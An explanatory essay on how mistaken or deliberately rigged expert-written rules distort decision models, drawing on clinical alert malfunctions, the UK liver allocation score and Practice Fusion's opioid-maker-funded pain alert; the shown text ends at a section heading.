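# Mistaken and malicious expert-written rules in decision models, and whether publishing and reviewing the rules guards against them

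## What expert-written constraints are and how they enter a decision model

A decision model is software that decides individual cases, ranks them or recommends what to do about them. It may help determine who gets a loan, which child a hospital treats for sepsis, or whose benefit claim goes to an investigator. Some decision models apply only fixed rules, some learn patterns from past cases, and many do both. The parts that are not learned from data often come from domain experts, such as doctors, benefits officials and credit officers, whom the builders consult for their knowledge of the field rather than any skill in building models. Their contributions become constraints, meaning any rules, thresholds, weights or required relationships that limit what the model may output or learn.

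A constraint applies to every case it covers, so one bad constraint can bias thousands of decisions in the same direction. A constraint is mis-specified if an expert writes it in good faith but it fails to express what the expert intended, or expresses something false. A malicious constraint is written to serve an interest that the people affected cannot see. For example, Practice Fusion, a seller of patient-record software, took an opioid maker's money to shape an alert for doctors. The natural remedy for both problems is to publish the rules so that other people can review them. How well this works depends a good deal on where the rule sits in the model, who wrote it and who can read it.

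### Why builders ask experts for rules

The textbook reason for adding expert-written rules to a model is scarce data. Von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019) put it first in *Informed Machine Learning*, their survey of ways to add prior knowledge to learning systems. This reason may apply less widely than it sounds. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) predicted ten-year survival from the records of 85,432 prostate cancer patients, training each model with and without clinicians' rules. The rules improved accuracy when the model had only 100 or 200 patients to learn from. With larger training sets, the two versions performed about equally well.

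Data can also be plentiful but out of date. If a lender changes its approval policy, its archive still reflects the old one, and enough new cases may take a long time to accumulate. Alkan, Wei and colleagues (2022) built the method in *FROTE* for this situation.

Some rules come from the law. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) lets a creditor use age as a predictor in a statistically sound scoring system, but the system may not count an elderly applicant's age against them. A model could not learn this rule from repayment data, however much it had. Lenders must also explain refusals, which pushes them towards models whose workings they can explain over the phone. Koklev notes in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) that European data protection law requires firms to give customers "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated credit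 decisions.

Models can also learn absurd patterns. Several research groups have found that models trained on hospital records predict a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma, probably because these patients get earlier and more intensive care, so more of them survive. A hospital that used such a model to decide admissions could turn away asthmatic patients who need that care to survive. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) found that the same kind of model's predicted risk dropped sharply once a patient passed 100, to about the level of someone thirty years younger.

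Accuracy scores do not reliably reveal these patterns. Vallon and colleagues trained an unconstrained model on all 68,345 patients in their training pool, and its predicted survival still rose and fell as the cancer stage increased. The constrained model's predicted survival fell steadily, as clinicians expect. Both models had an AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor) of 0.77, so choosing between them required clinicians' knowledge as well as the data.

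Constraints of this kind usually reduce accuracy only slightly. Koklev compared credit models with and without directional rules (for example, that more debt relative to income must never lower the predicted risk of default) on five public datasets. The rules lowered AUC by between roughly zero and about 2.9%, and typically by less than 0.2% on large datasets. Builders may accept a larger loss when a rule expresses a duty rather than a fact, and a test score cannot show whether such a rule is a good one. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (2020) argues for imposing social norms in this way, but acknowledges that the ethical rule may lower measured accuracy if the data are biased.

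### The routes by which a rule enters

A public official might say that the more people a project would serve, the more likely it should be to get funding. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to show that the same rule can be built into a model in several ways. The builder can change the data, change what the training process minimises, or restrict which models it can consider. The choice matters to anyone who later wants to find and check the rule.

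The simplest place to apply a rule is after the model has produced its output. For example, a lender's model estimates that an applicant has a 3% chance of default, and then a separate line of code refuses her because she is under 18. Anyone with access to the code can read that line. Alkan and colleagues discuss a tool called Overlay, which adds a layer of expert rules to a finished model without retraining it. They warn that as these patches accumulate, the system may become too complex to maintain.

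The rules in a points system are also easy to read, at least in principle. A scorecard might add 30 points for a steady job, subtract 50 for a missed payment and approve anyone above 200, and an expert can set any of those numbers by hand. But the choice of scorecard can also be a rule, and a reviewer who read only one card would miss it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the American regulator, warns in its commentary on the age rule that a lender who sorts applicants by age into separate scorecards, with the elderly in a narrower age band, is still scoring age.

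A constraint can also act during training, while the model is still learning. The standard form is:

minimise *f*(*x*) subject to *g*(*x*) ≤ 0

Here *x* stands for the model's adjustable numbers (not for an applicant), *f*(*x*) is the model's error on past cases, and *g*(*x*) measures how badly the model breaks the rule. For the debt rule, *g*(*x*) could be the largest drop in predicted risk that any increase in debt produces, other things equal. Requiring *g*(*x*) ≤ 0 then rules out any such drop. To get their constraints, Vallon and colleagues surveyed five clinicians, who said for each patient feature whether an increase would always raise or always lower the chance of survival. The team kept the features on which a majority agreed, discussed them with its main clinical collaborator, and ended up with nine, including age, tumour stage and PSA level (a blood marker for prostate cancer).

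Many builders use a softer version with a penalty term:

minimise *f*(*x*) + *c* · *g*(*x*)

The new symbol *c* is a fixed number, zero or larger, that sets how heavily a violation counts against accuracy. The two forms look like near relatives, but Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show that they can give quite different answers. Take a toy problem: make cos *x* as small as possible for *x* between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin *x* at or below 0.5. The right answer is *x* = π/6, where sin *x* is exactly 0.5. Now minimise cos *x* + *c* · sin *x* instead. With *c* below 1 the answer jumps to π/2, where sin *x* is double the limit. With *c* above 1 it jumps to 0, which satisfies the rule with far more room than necessary and gives the worst possible value of cos *x*. No value of *c* lands on π/6. (For well-behaved convex problems the right *c* does exist, though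 builders rarely know it in advance.)

Their other complaint bears more directly on oversight. A stated limit is a claim about the model that someone can check and dispute, and loosening it is a visible change. Lowering *c* also loosens the rule, but it looks like routine tuning to a colleague. Builders can partly address this by checking whether the fitted model follows the rule. In the worked example from *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), subject-matter knowledge fixed the direction of six out of ten variables, and the training procedure raised the penalty until the fitted model satisfied these constraints.

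Experts can edit some types of model by hand, without using mathematics. A generalised additive model computes its score as a baseline plus one separate curve per feature, such as age or temperature, so a person can look at each curve and redraw it. Wang and colleagues built a tool for this, GAM Changer. Working with a physician, they removed the effect of asthma from a pneumonia model and raised the curve for patients over 100 to match slightly younger ones. The age edit lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. A harmful edit to so small a group could change accuracy just as little, so checking overall accuracy may not reveal it. One of the seven data scientists who tried the tool said that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want", and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards cannot guarantee against malicious manipulation.

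A rule can instead enter a model through the training data. In FROTE, which Alkan and colleagues propose, an expert writes a feedback rule in the form "if these conditions hold, then this outcome", for example to approve loans for younger applicants than before. If the user permits it, the software relabels or removes existing cases that contradict the rule. It then generates synthetic cases that fit the rule and retrains the model, keeping each batch of synthetic cases only if the retrained model does better on a combined measure of agreement with the rules and accuracy on cases outside them. Experts can contradict one another, so somebody must first resolve the conflicts by excluding the cases where the rules overlap, blending the two outcomes or asking the experts to agree. The rule isn't written anywhere in the final model, so a reviewer would need the original rule, the altered data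 or a set of test cases to check it.

The newest way to give a model expert rules is to write them in plain text. A benefits office might put its savings limit and list of exemptions into a system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before the user's text, and have the model sort claims accordingly. Anyone can read such a rule, but nothing in the mechanism forces the model to apply it as written. Written rules also don't make up for missing data by themselves. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) reports tests of four language models on classification tasks with few labelled examples. Expert rules alone scored between 0.573 and 0.653, worse than sixteen labelled examples alone (0.620 to 0.718). Rules combined with background context about the task scored 0.732 to 0.862. The experiments covered only rules that agreed with what the models had already learned, so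 they don't show what happens when an expert's rule, right or wrong, contradicts it.

### Who counts as an expert

All these routes start with someone the builders call an expert, but research papers often don't say what qualifies that person. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 papers that describe the development of machine learning systems and refer to experts or non-experts in their titles. They found no explicit criteria for who qualified in 51 of the papers, and for 29 papers they could not even infer a definition. In one case, the "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. Papers that did give a basis mostly used education, certification or profession.

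The experts in the review mostly supplied or labelled data (37 instances) or answered questions about how an established process works (32). Díaz and Smith counted only four instances in which experts helped decide what the system should predict and how people should use it. This matters for the quality of rules, because a doctor who labels scans or answers a survey may never learn what the builders did with the answers. The sample comes from a search of paper titles in English, and it covers research papers rather than deployed products, so a bank or a hospital may keep better records. Still, papers that mention experts in their titles are probably more careful than average.

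Qualified people also disagree. Wang and colleagues showed their seven data scientists, four of whom worked in finance, a loan model that gave people with almost no debt a slightly worse score than people with a little. Five thought the pattern made sense, since such applicants may have no borrowing history. Two of those five flattened it anyway, for different reasons. Another left it in place, and another wanted to ask a finance expert first. If any one of them had written the rule alone, the finished model would not have shown that the others disagreed.

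### Model specifications and behaviour specifications

A model specification is the written record of a decision model's rules, thresholds, assumptions, authors and reasons. A good one includes each rule's provenance, meaning who wrote or changed it, when, on what evidence and with whose funding. GAM Changer, for example, already keeps part of such a record. It stores every edit with a timestamp, an identifier and a message, though this log would not show who was paying the editor. One data scientist said the log could help with the documentation that auditors review.

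A behaviour specification, despite the confusingly similar name, is a different thing, a developer's document stating how a language model is meant to behave across all sorts of conversations. Examples include Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which OpenAI publishes partly so that outsiders can understand and discuss its choices. Many people call these documents "model specifications" too, while *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of policy briefs from Georgetown University's CSET, uses "specification" for the whole task of conveying to a system what its designers want.

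The benefits office with its system prompt would depend on both the behaviour specification, which the language model's developer wrote, and a model specification, where the office's own savings limit and exemptions belong. A reader can work out by hand what a scorecard's decision should be from its specification, but for a language model can only say what the decision ought to be and then check adherence, the degree to which the running system does what its specification says.

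### Who gets to read the rules

People argue about "transparency" as if it were a switch, but a specification can be open to very different readers. From the most closed arrangement to the most open:

1. Internal only. The builder's staff, and perhaps the customer's, can read the rules.
2. A regulator. Banks, for instance, must validate and document their default models and be able to explain them to supervisors, as Koklev describes.
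3. Confidential reviewers, meaning qualified outsiders who examine the specification and may not disclose it.
4. A court or an affected person, on request. A refused borrower who asks for an explanation falls here.
5. Everyone. Only this counts as publication.

The order is a little rough, because readers differ in how much they see as well as in number. A refused borrower may get a few sentences about her own case, while the regulator gets the full documentation. A company can also publish its thresholds without saying who proposed them.

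Publication and review can each happen without the other. A bank supervisor can check a loan-default model line by line even if customers never see it. A hospital can post four hundred alert rules on its website without any cardiologist ever reading them.

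## How an honest mistake in a rule changes decisions

Suppose a model decides who gets a certain kind of care, and it decides correctly for 9,200 of 10,000 applicants. The applicants include 200 people with a rare condition, all of whom are entitled to the care, and the model grants it to 180 of them. A medical adviser then adds a rule that refuses everyone with the condition, perhaps because she has confused it with a similar one that the scheme excludes. The rule makes those 180 correct decisions wrong and changes no others. The model's overall accuracy falls from 92.0% to 90.2%, and its accuracy for people with the condition falls from 90% to zero.

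A team could easily overlook the change in overall accuracy. It amounts to about nine decisions in a test set of 500 cases, and builders often accept a small loss of accuracy to use a rule they trust.

They might not even see a loss, because someone has to label the right decision in each test case, and the obvious person to ask is the expert who wrote the rule. If the adviser labels the cases, she marks all 200 people as ones the model should refuse. By her labels, the old model was right about only 20 of them and scored 90.4% overall, while the new model was right about all 200 and scored 92.2%.

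| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy, all 10,000 applicants | 92.0% | 90.2% |
| True accuracy, the 200 with the condition | 90% | 0% |
| Accuracy by the adviser's labels, all 10,000 | 90.4% | 92.2% |

The apparent gain equals the real loss, whatever the numbers. If the group is a share *s* of all applicants, and the model was right about a fraction *a* of the group before the rule was added, the rule lowers true accuracy by *s* × *a* and raises accuracy as the adviser measures it by the same amount. Here that is 0.02 × 0.9, or 1.8 percentage points. To catch the mistake, the team would need labels from someone who doesn't share the adviser's belief, and preferably a separate result for people with the condition.

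A rule can be wrong in other ways, and the kind of mistake affects who gets a bad decision and whether anybody notices.

### Rules that point the wrong way

Many expert rules fix only a direction, such as "more debt must never lower the predicted risk". An expert can get the direction backwards, or impose one direction on a relationship that has two. In sepsis, for example, abnormally high and abnormally low temperatures are both bad signs. If the builder requires predicted risk never to fall as temperature rises, the model cannot give a patient at 34°C a higher risk than an otherwise identical patient at 37°C, however many patients with low temperatures died in the training data.

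A backwards rule usually makes the model more or less stop using the feature, rather than predict the opposite of the truth. Training still fits each curve to the data as closely as the rule allows, and if a rule keeps a curve from going down, the closest it can get to a downward trend is a flat line.

Vallon and colleagues measured the damage wrong rules did in their prostate cancer study. Their nine rules came from the survey of five clinicians, in which three votes were enough to put a rule forward. Under each rule, survival fell as the feature rose. The team reversed all nine, so that the model could never predict worse survival for an older patient or a more advanced tumour. They trained 300 models at each of 18 training sizes, from 100 patients to 8,000. The reversed rules made the model significantly worse than an unconstrained one at every size, whereas the original rules had never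 done so.

This is good news about gross errors, but the team reversed nine rules at once, including those for age and cancer stage, which must have been among the model's best predictors of survival. The study didn't test a single backwards rule for a minor feature, which would probably do much less harm, especially if other features carried similar information.

Accuracy is also limited in a more basic way, because the same data and training procedure can produce many models that score equally well but behave differently. Machine learning researchers call this underspecification. The models with and without the clinicians' rules were an example. Their accuracy was the same, but as the training sets grew, the average gap between their predictions shrank at first and then levelled off well above zero. In such cases, an expert's rule can push the choice towards either model without affecting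 the score, so the test data cannot show whether the rule is right.

Vallon and colleagues also tested whether clinicians could tell the models apart. Six clinicians reviewed 36 patients each, 216 in all. For each patient, they saw two bar charts, one from each model, showing the five features that mattered most to the prediction and how much each raised or lowered it. They then picked the better prediction without knowing how the models differed. They chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), no better than chance, even though the team had selected pairs of models whose explanations differed more than usual. The clinicians' average confidence was about 2.6 out of 5 whichever model they picked.

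The clinicians did somewhat better when the two explanations differed more, with the odds of choosing the constrained model rising by about a third for each extra unit on the paper's scale of difference. The authors take this as early evidence that doctors' preferences could one day help to train such models. That seems fair, though only one clinician reviewed each patient and all the models were trained on just 400 patients. The comparison looks like a weak way to catch a wrong rule, because a bar chart for a single patient doesn't show what the model would have predicted at a different cancer stage. But a doctor would probably object at once to a curve on which survival improves as the cancer advances.

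### Thresholds and missing exceptions

A wrong threshold affects only the people who fall between the number in the rule and the correct one. Patients who receive liposomal bupivacaine, a long-acting anaesthetic, can come to harm if they get certain other anaesthetics within 96 hours, so one hospital built an alert. If the builder had typed 69 instead of 96, the alert would have wrongly stayed silent for patients between 69 and 96 hours. It would still have worked correctly at 10 hours and at 200 hours, so a tester who tried only those two cases would have found nothing wrong.

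The harm from a wrong limit depends on how many people fall between it and the correct one. An income limit that is slightly too low could affect thousands of families, because many families earn about that much. A wrong adjustment to the input can have the same effect as a wrong limit. For example, the race coefficient in older kidney function estimates made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier.

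The right number in a rule doesn't help if the software fails to apply it. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* (Prictor, 2022), a legal analysis of faulty medical software, describes a large Korean hospital that introduced automatic checks on orders for high-risk drugs. Nine orders above the maximum dose still got through. Staff then found and corrected an error in the program, and saw no more such orders.

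The real anaesthetic alert had a different problem. It also fired for patients who had lidocaine on their skin, where the drug doesn't carry the same risk. The builder had left out an exception. This alert is one of nine faults that Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, collected from their own hospitals and earlier records. Clinical decision support is software in a patient record system that prompts clinicians with alerts or suggested actions. All nine faults concerned the route by which a drug enters the body:

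| What the rule should do | What went wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest treatment for smokers who take no drug to help them quit | The drug list included a nasal spray for dry eyes | Missing alert |
| Suggest a beta-blocker for heart patients who take none | The list included eye drops for glaucoma | Missing alert |
| Find older people on several blood pressure drugs for a trial | The list included a hair-loss treatment | Wrong people selected |
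| Put people with weakened immunity first for COVID-19 vaccines | The tool treated steroid injections into a joint as long-term steroid use | Wrong people prioritised |
| Suggest blood tests for patients on cyclosporine | The rule covered cyclosporine eye drops | Needless alert |
| Warn about duplicate steroids | The rule covered skin creams and eye drops | Needless alert |
| Warn about two blood thinners at once | A setting ignored duplicates with different routes | Missing alert |
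| Warn about drugs that disturb heart rhythm | The rule covered antibiotic eye drops | Needless alert |
| Warn about a second anaesthetic within 96 hours | The rule covered lidocaine on the skin | Needless alert |

Most of these rules sound correct in English. Patients on cyclosporine, which prevents the rejection of transplanted organs, need regular blood tests, and a doctor who says so doesn't bother to add "unless it's the eye drops", because another doctor would assume the exception without noticing. The software identifies drugs only by ingredient, so it applies the rule to every form of cyclosporine, including the eye drops. An expert who checks the wording of such a rule may therefore approve it, while one who looks at the list of drugs it covers has a decent chance of spotting the eye drops.

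Prictor describes a hypothetical case, adapted from an American case report, in which an engineer misunderstands how a drug database is organized. The database sorts certain blood pressure medicines into alpha-blockers, beta-blockers and drugs that do both. The engineer assumes that the combined drugs also appear in the other two groups, but they don't. A heart attack patient is already taking a combined drug. The software looks for a beta-blocker, finds none and recommends one. The doctor follows the advice, and the patient dies at home three days later from an overdose of beta-blockers. The guideline is sound, the database is accurate and the code does what the engineer intended, so each piece makes sense on its own.

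Needless alerts are easier to detect than missing ones because they annoy people, who then complain. Doctors overrode the cyclosporine alert and left comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!", and similar comments exposed the faults in the heart-rhythm and anaesthetic alerts. Missing alerts prompt no such comments. One author discovered the problem with the stop-smoking alert only because he happened to see a Facebook advertisement for the nasal spray and wondered whether his hospital's lists included it.

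### Rules that stop being right

The stop-smoking alert worked correctly until 2021. Its list included varenicline, then a tablet that helps people quit smoking. That year, American regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. When someone added the spray to the hospital's drug database, it joined the list automatically because it had the same ingredient, without anyone changing the rule. The software then treated smokers who used the spray for dry eyes as already getting help to quit.

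Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated failures of this kind in detail and found only two earlier reports of similar malfunctions, both more than 20 years old. Their study began by accident in February 2013, when one of the researchers was demonstrating the record system at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and an alert failed to appear. The alert was meant for patients who had taken amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid, for at least a year and had not had a thyroid test in the past year. The team found that in November 2009 someone had changed the system's internal code for amiodarone from 40 to 7099, but the alert still checked for 40.

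The failure was hard to see because it came on gradually. Existing patients kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients had the new code, but none of them would have triggered an alert in the first year anyway. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as old patients stopped taking the drug and new ones started. Wright and colleagues estimated from the normal pattern that the system should have produced 33,293 alerts during the fault, but it produced 23,519. The number of patients affected was smaller than the number of missing alerts, because one patient can trigger the same alert many times.

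The team then plotted the daily count for all 201 active alerts and looked for odd shapes. They immediately noticed that an alert to test two-year-olds for lead, which Massachusetts law requires doctors to do regularly, had stopped in 2009 and started again in 2011. Somebody had added conditions for the child's sex and smoking status to the rule and left both blank. The software treated a blank condition as false, so the alert could never appear. The team suspects that an engineer meant to edit a different rule. Over 850 days the hospital missed roughly 177,000 alerts, again counting repeats. The staff's log of rule changes had no entry for this rule after 2006, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what the rule had been.

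Two other faults at the hospital were much more obvious, and users complained about both almost immediately. In one, a database problem caused a separate drug classification service to return no class for aspirin and similar drugs, so for 19 days doctors saw an alert to prescribe them to heart patients who already took them. In the other, a routine software upgrade set off hundreds of thousands of spurious reminders, including one to order a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy.

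Wright and colleagues emailed a survey to a mailing list of chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for hospital software, to find out whether other hospitals had such problems. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction, and 19 saw them at least once a year. Eighteen had seen changes to codes or data fields contribute to a malfunction, and the same number had seen software upgrades do so. Twenty-four had learned of faults from users, while only six had found any by reviewing reports of how their alerts performed. None was totally confident that existing checks would catch every malfunction before it reached users.

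Prictor cites the 93% who had seen a malfunction as confirmation that such errors are frequent, but a survey of 29 volunteers cannot establish that. People who have had trouble with alerts are more likely to answer a survey about them, and Wright and colleagues say that the sample is not representative. Still, the survey makes it unlikely that the Boston hospital was unusual. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018), a later study by an overlapping team, reports similar patterns across organisations and record systems, including faults that followed code changes, upgrades and moves from one computing environment to another.

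This kind of mistake limits what a single review can achieve. A panel of heart specialists who read the amiodarone rule in October 2009 would have rightly approved it, but a month later the rule was broken.

### Sound rules that conflict

Two of the nine medication faults need opposite fixes. Doctors who prescribe steroid tablets don't want a duplicate-treatment warning just because the patient also has a steroid cream, so the sensible rule is to ignore duplicates that enter the body by different routes. But a patient who takes one blood thinner by mouth and another by injection could bleed dangerously, so the warning should appear despite the different routes. One hospital had applied the first rule to every drug and lost the warning about blood thinners. A single setting for the whole record system cannot get both cases right, and the 2022 study recommends setting it drug by drug.

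*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists conflicting dependencies as a cause of malfunction, for instance when two alerts have the same trigger or cover overlapping stages of a clinician's work. Rules can conflict outside hospitals too. A benefits office might have one rule to pay anyone who faces eviction within a day, and another to pay nobody until staff have confirmed their identity. Both rules apply to someone who is about to lose her home and cannot find her passport. If nobody has thought about her case, the outcome depends on which rule the programmer put first. A reviewer who reads the rules one at a time could approve both without noticing the conflict.

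For rules that act during training, the result depends on how the builder wrote them. If two strict limits *g*₁(*x*) ≤ 0 and *g*₂(*x*) ≤ 0 cannot both hold, no model satisfies them, and a builder who checks will discover the conflict. With penalties, the builder instead minimises:

*f*(*x*) + *c*₁ · *g*₁(*x*) + *c*₂ · *g*₂(*x*)

Training still produces a model, and the relative sizes of *c*₁ and *c*₂ influence which rule overrides the other. The two experts who supplied the rules may never learn of the conflict.

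### A measure that stands in badly for the goal

A doctor who saw any of these faults would recognise it as a mistake. A mistake in the definition of success is harder to see, because the model can do exactly what its builders asked and still not achieve what they wanted.

The United Kingdom's system for sharing out donated livers is a good example. Since 2018, when a liver becomes available for a patient on the national waiting list, software has ranked the candidates by a number called the Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the public body's own description of the system, gives its expected results as more years of life from the available livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, explain how the score works.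 It combines 28 characteristics of the donor and the patient to estimate:

benefit = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

The formula matches the goal closely, except that the model looks only five years ahead. The developers chose five years because they had data readily available for that period but not for longer ones.

Two invented patients are 30 and 60 years old. Without a transplant, the younger one can expect to live for 3.5 of the next five years, and the older one for 2. With a transplant, both can expect about 4.5, which is roughly what the real model predicts for most groups of patients. The younger patient's benefit is 1 year and the older patient's is 2.5, so the older patient gets the liver. If the transplant would in fact give the younger patient 25 extra years and the older one 10, almost all of the difference would come after year five,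 which the score doesn't count.

The limit also makes predicted survival with a transplant nearly the same for everyone, so that half of the formula barely affects the ranking. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures how soon a patient would die without a transplant. Yet the previous formula already estimated how ill a patient was, using a few blood markers, and the main argument for replacing it was that the new one would also account for survival after the transplant.

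Ranking people by an imperfect measure makes its errors matter more. The measure can be written as *M* = *V* + *e*, where *V* is the true benefit and *e* is the error. Choosing the person with the highest *M* favours people with a high *e* as well as people with a high *V*. If *V* and *e* are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, then someone who scores 2 units above average on *M* has an expected true benefit only 1 unit above average. The higher the score, the larger the expected shortfall. This is one version of Goodhart's law, that a good measure tends to become a bad one when people make it a target, and it can happen without anyone cheating. The problem is worse with the liver score because *e* isn't random. It is mostly minus the years gained after year five, so it counts most heavily against the young patients who stand to gain the most.

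In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned through official channels that a five-year cap would understate the benefit to younger patients. Narayanan and colleagues could not find out why the developers kept the cap. In 2023 the *Financial Times* investigated the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, who had learned by chance that the score existed. A liver specialist told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. According to Narayanan and colleagues, a 2024 study in *The Lancet* confirmed a severe bias against younger patients. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites a BBC report of NHS figures showing that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60.

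The score also disadvantaged patients with liver cancer, through a different mistake. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) called for more transparency about the system. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the implausible output was that the model predicted that patients with cancer would survive longer without a transplant than otherwise identical patients without cancer. Patients with cancer therefore appeared to need a liver less, and in the scheme's first three years they rarely received one through the score. The developers had built separate equations for the two groups from different data sources. Narayanan and colleagues think this may be why the fault lasted so long, since nobody could see it in the coefficients. Finding it required running simulated patients through the model and comparing the results.

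The scheme has also had good results. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, report that in its first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after transplant did not worsen. This was an internal evaluation, since the authors include the core group of the scheme's advisory body. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the system saves more lives than the one before it, but suspect that the improvement is due to a better estimate of need, or to the move from regional lists to a national one.

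Giving each liver to whoever would otherwise die soonest is a different policy from maximising the years of life gained, and choosing between them is an ethical decision. Someone could defend the first policy, and a reader who commented on the essay pointed out that rationing livers requires some rule. But here the choice seems to have followed largely from how many years of data were available.

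The developers have since revised the score but not replaced it. They updated its estimates on 4 October 2022, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *NLOS 90 month monitoring report*. Narayanan and colleagues say this revision dealt with the cancer problem but left the five-year cap alone. In 2025 a formal review of the scheme sought the public's views. Patient groups responded by asking for a review of the weight the score gives to age, and for independent experts to check the calculation and share it openly (PSC Support, *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response*, 2025). The allocation policy that took effect that October still offers livers through the scheme (NHS Blood and Transplant, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation*, 2025). In a paper for its liver advisers late that year, NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) reported that its statisticians were still helping to evaluate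 and carry out any changes the review required.

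## How a rule can be rigged on purpose

The engineers and doctors behind Boston's faulty alerts wanted their rules to work, and so did the developers of the liver score. Someone who writes a malicious rule has a different aim and hides it from the people the model is supposed to serve. Practice Fusion's pain alert is one example. The San Francisco company gave doctors free patient-record software and earned money by building alerts for drug companies. One customer sold extended-release opioids, highly addictive painkillers that release their dose over many hours. Court papers call this customer "Pharma Co. X", and *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision* (Li and Zhou, 2025) identifies it as Purdue Pharma.

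The fullest account is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which quotes Practice Fusion's internal emails. Practice Fusion admitted these facts in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend charges as long as a company meets certain conditions. The drug company was not a party to the agreement, so the document gives the prosecutors' version as Practice Fusion accepted it.

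### How the drug company shaped the alert

The two companies began talking in 2013. Early on, they considered a tool to help doctors check patients for a history of substance abuse before starting them on long-term opioid treatment, but they dropped it. By March 2015 the drug company was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses. Practice Fusion proposed an alert based on the "brand objectives" for the drug company's three extended-release opioids. Those objectives included reaching patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous but less profitable for the drug company.

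Practice Fusion's staff estimated that the alert would bring in 2,777 extra patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. "Don't include the ROI in the proposal," one of them told colleagues, adding that they would explain the return on investment in person. The staff also offered to run a research study, partly to make the deal look like a legitimate medical project. According to an internal email sent after a meeting in September 2015, the customer's product managers had no interest in the study, and for them "this was all about marketing".

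Under the contract, which took effect on 1 March 2016, the drug company agreed to pay $144,600 for an analysis of past data and $815,100 for work on the alert. The money came from its marketing department. The contract stated that the project would follow national evidence-based guidelines and would not encourage doctors to prescribe the company's products, but both sides understood that the project's purpose was to increase prescriptions of extended-release opioids.

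The drug company's marketers also helped with the design. In January 2016 the company's director of e-marketing proposed letting doctors tick a box to record that they had started a patient on an extended-release opioid. A few days later, a Practice Fusion sales director replied with a draft that listed these drugs as a treatment option, as the marketers had asked. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer approved the change. Neither the sales director nor the chief medical officer had experience treating pain or prescribing such drugs. If Practice Fusion had kept a model specification, it could truthfully have recorded there that a senior doctor had approved the rule.

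### What the alerts did

The program went live on 6 July 2016 with three alerts:

1. The first encouraged doctors to record a pain score from zero to ten.
2. The second suggested a questionnaire about how bad the pain was and how it affected the patient's life. It appeared if a patient had scored four or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain.
3. The third told the doctor to create a follow-up plan. It appeared if a patient had scored four or more twice within four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire.

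The first alert thus helped produce the scores that triggered the other two. The doctor filled in the follow-up plan from a drop-down menu of nine entries in alphabetical order. Opioid therapy came sixth, after non-drug treatments such as physical therapy, and the entry named both short-acting and extended-release forms. The menu did not indicate that doctors should try some options before others.

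The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain on 15 March 2016, two weeks after the contract took effect and almost four months before the alerts went live. People working on the alert at both companies, including the chief medical officer, read the guideline but did not build its recommendations into the design.

| What the CDC recommended | What the alerts did |
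|---|---|
| Prefer non-drug treatments and non-opioid drugs for chronic pain | Listed opioids on equal footing with them |
| Consider opioids only if the expected benefits outweigh the risks | Offered them without any such check |
| Start with immediate-release opioids, not extended-release ones | Put both forms in the same menu entry |
| Reserve extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain | Offered them to patients who scored as low as four out of ten |
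| Consider them only after at least a week of daily immediate-release opioids | Offered them to patients who had never taken an opioid |
| Start with the lowest effective dose | Gave no advice about dose |
| Tell patients there is no good evidence of benefit from long-term use | Gave no such advice |

Offering an extended-release opioid to someone who has never taken an opioid is much harder to excuse than leaving out the advice about dose. The limited space in a drop-down menu might explain that omission.

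The alerts also departed from the drug's official label and from an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The label reserved the drug for pain severe enough to need daily, round-the-clock, long-term treatment when the alternatives were inadequate, but the menu applied no such test. The menu's list of other treatments came from the article, which had warned that it was not a guide to treating chronic pain. The drug company asked for the article's list plus opioids. The article also set out risk factors for overdose and precautions such as screening for addiction, but the alerts used none of this.

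The last document, a federal quality measure attached to the contract, called for a follow-up plan whenever an assessment found pain, but the alerts called for one only if the pain was chronic or the scores were high enough. On its own, this difference would have produced fewer prompts, so it is hard to see how it helped to sell opioids. It may have been an ordinary mistake in a rule that was otherwise rigged.

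### What happened to prescribing

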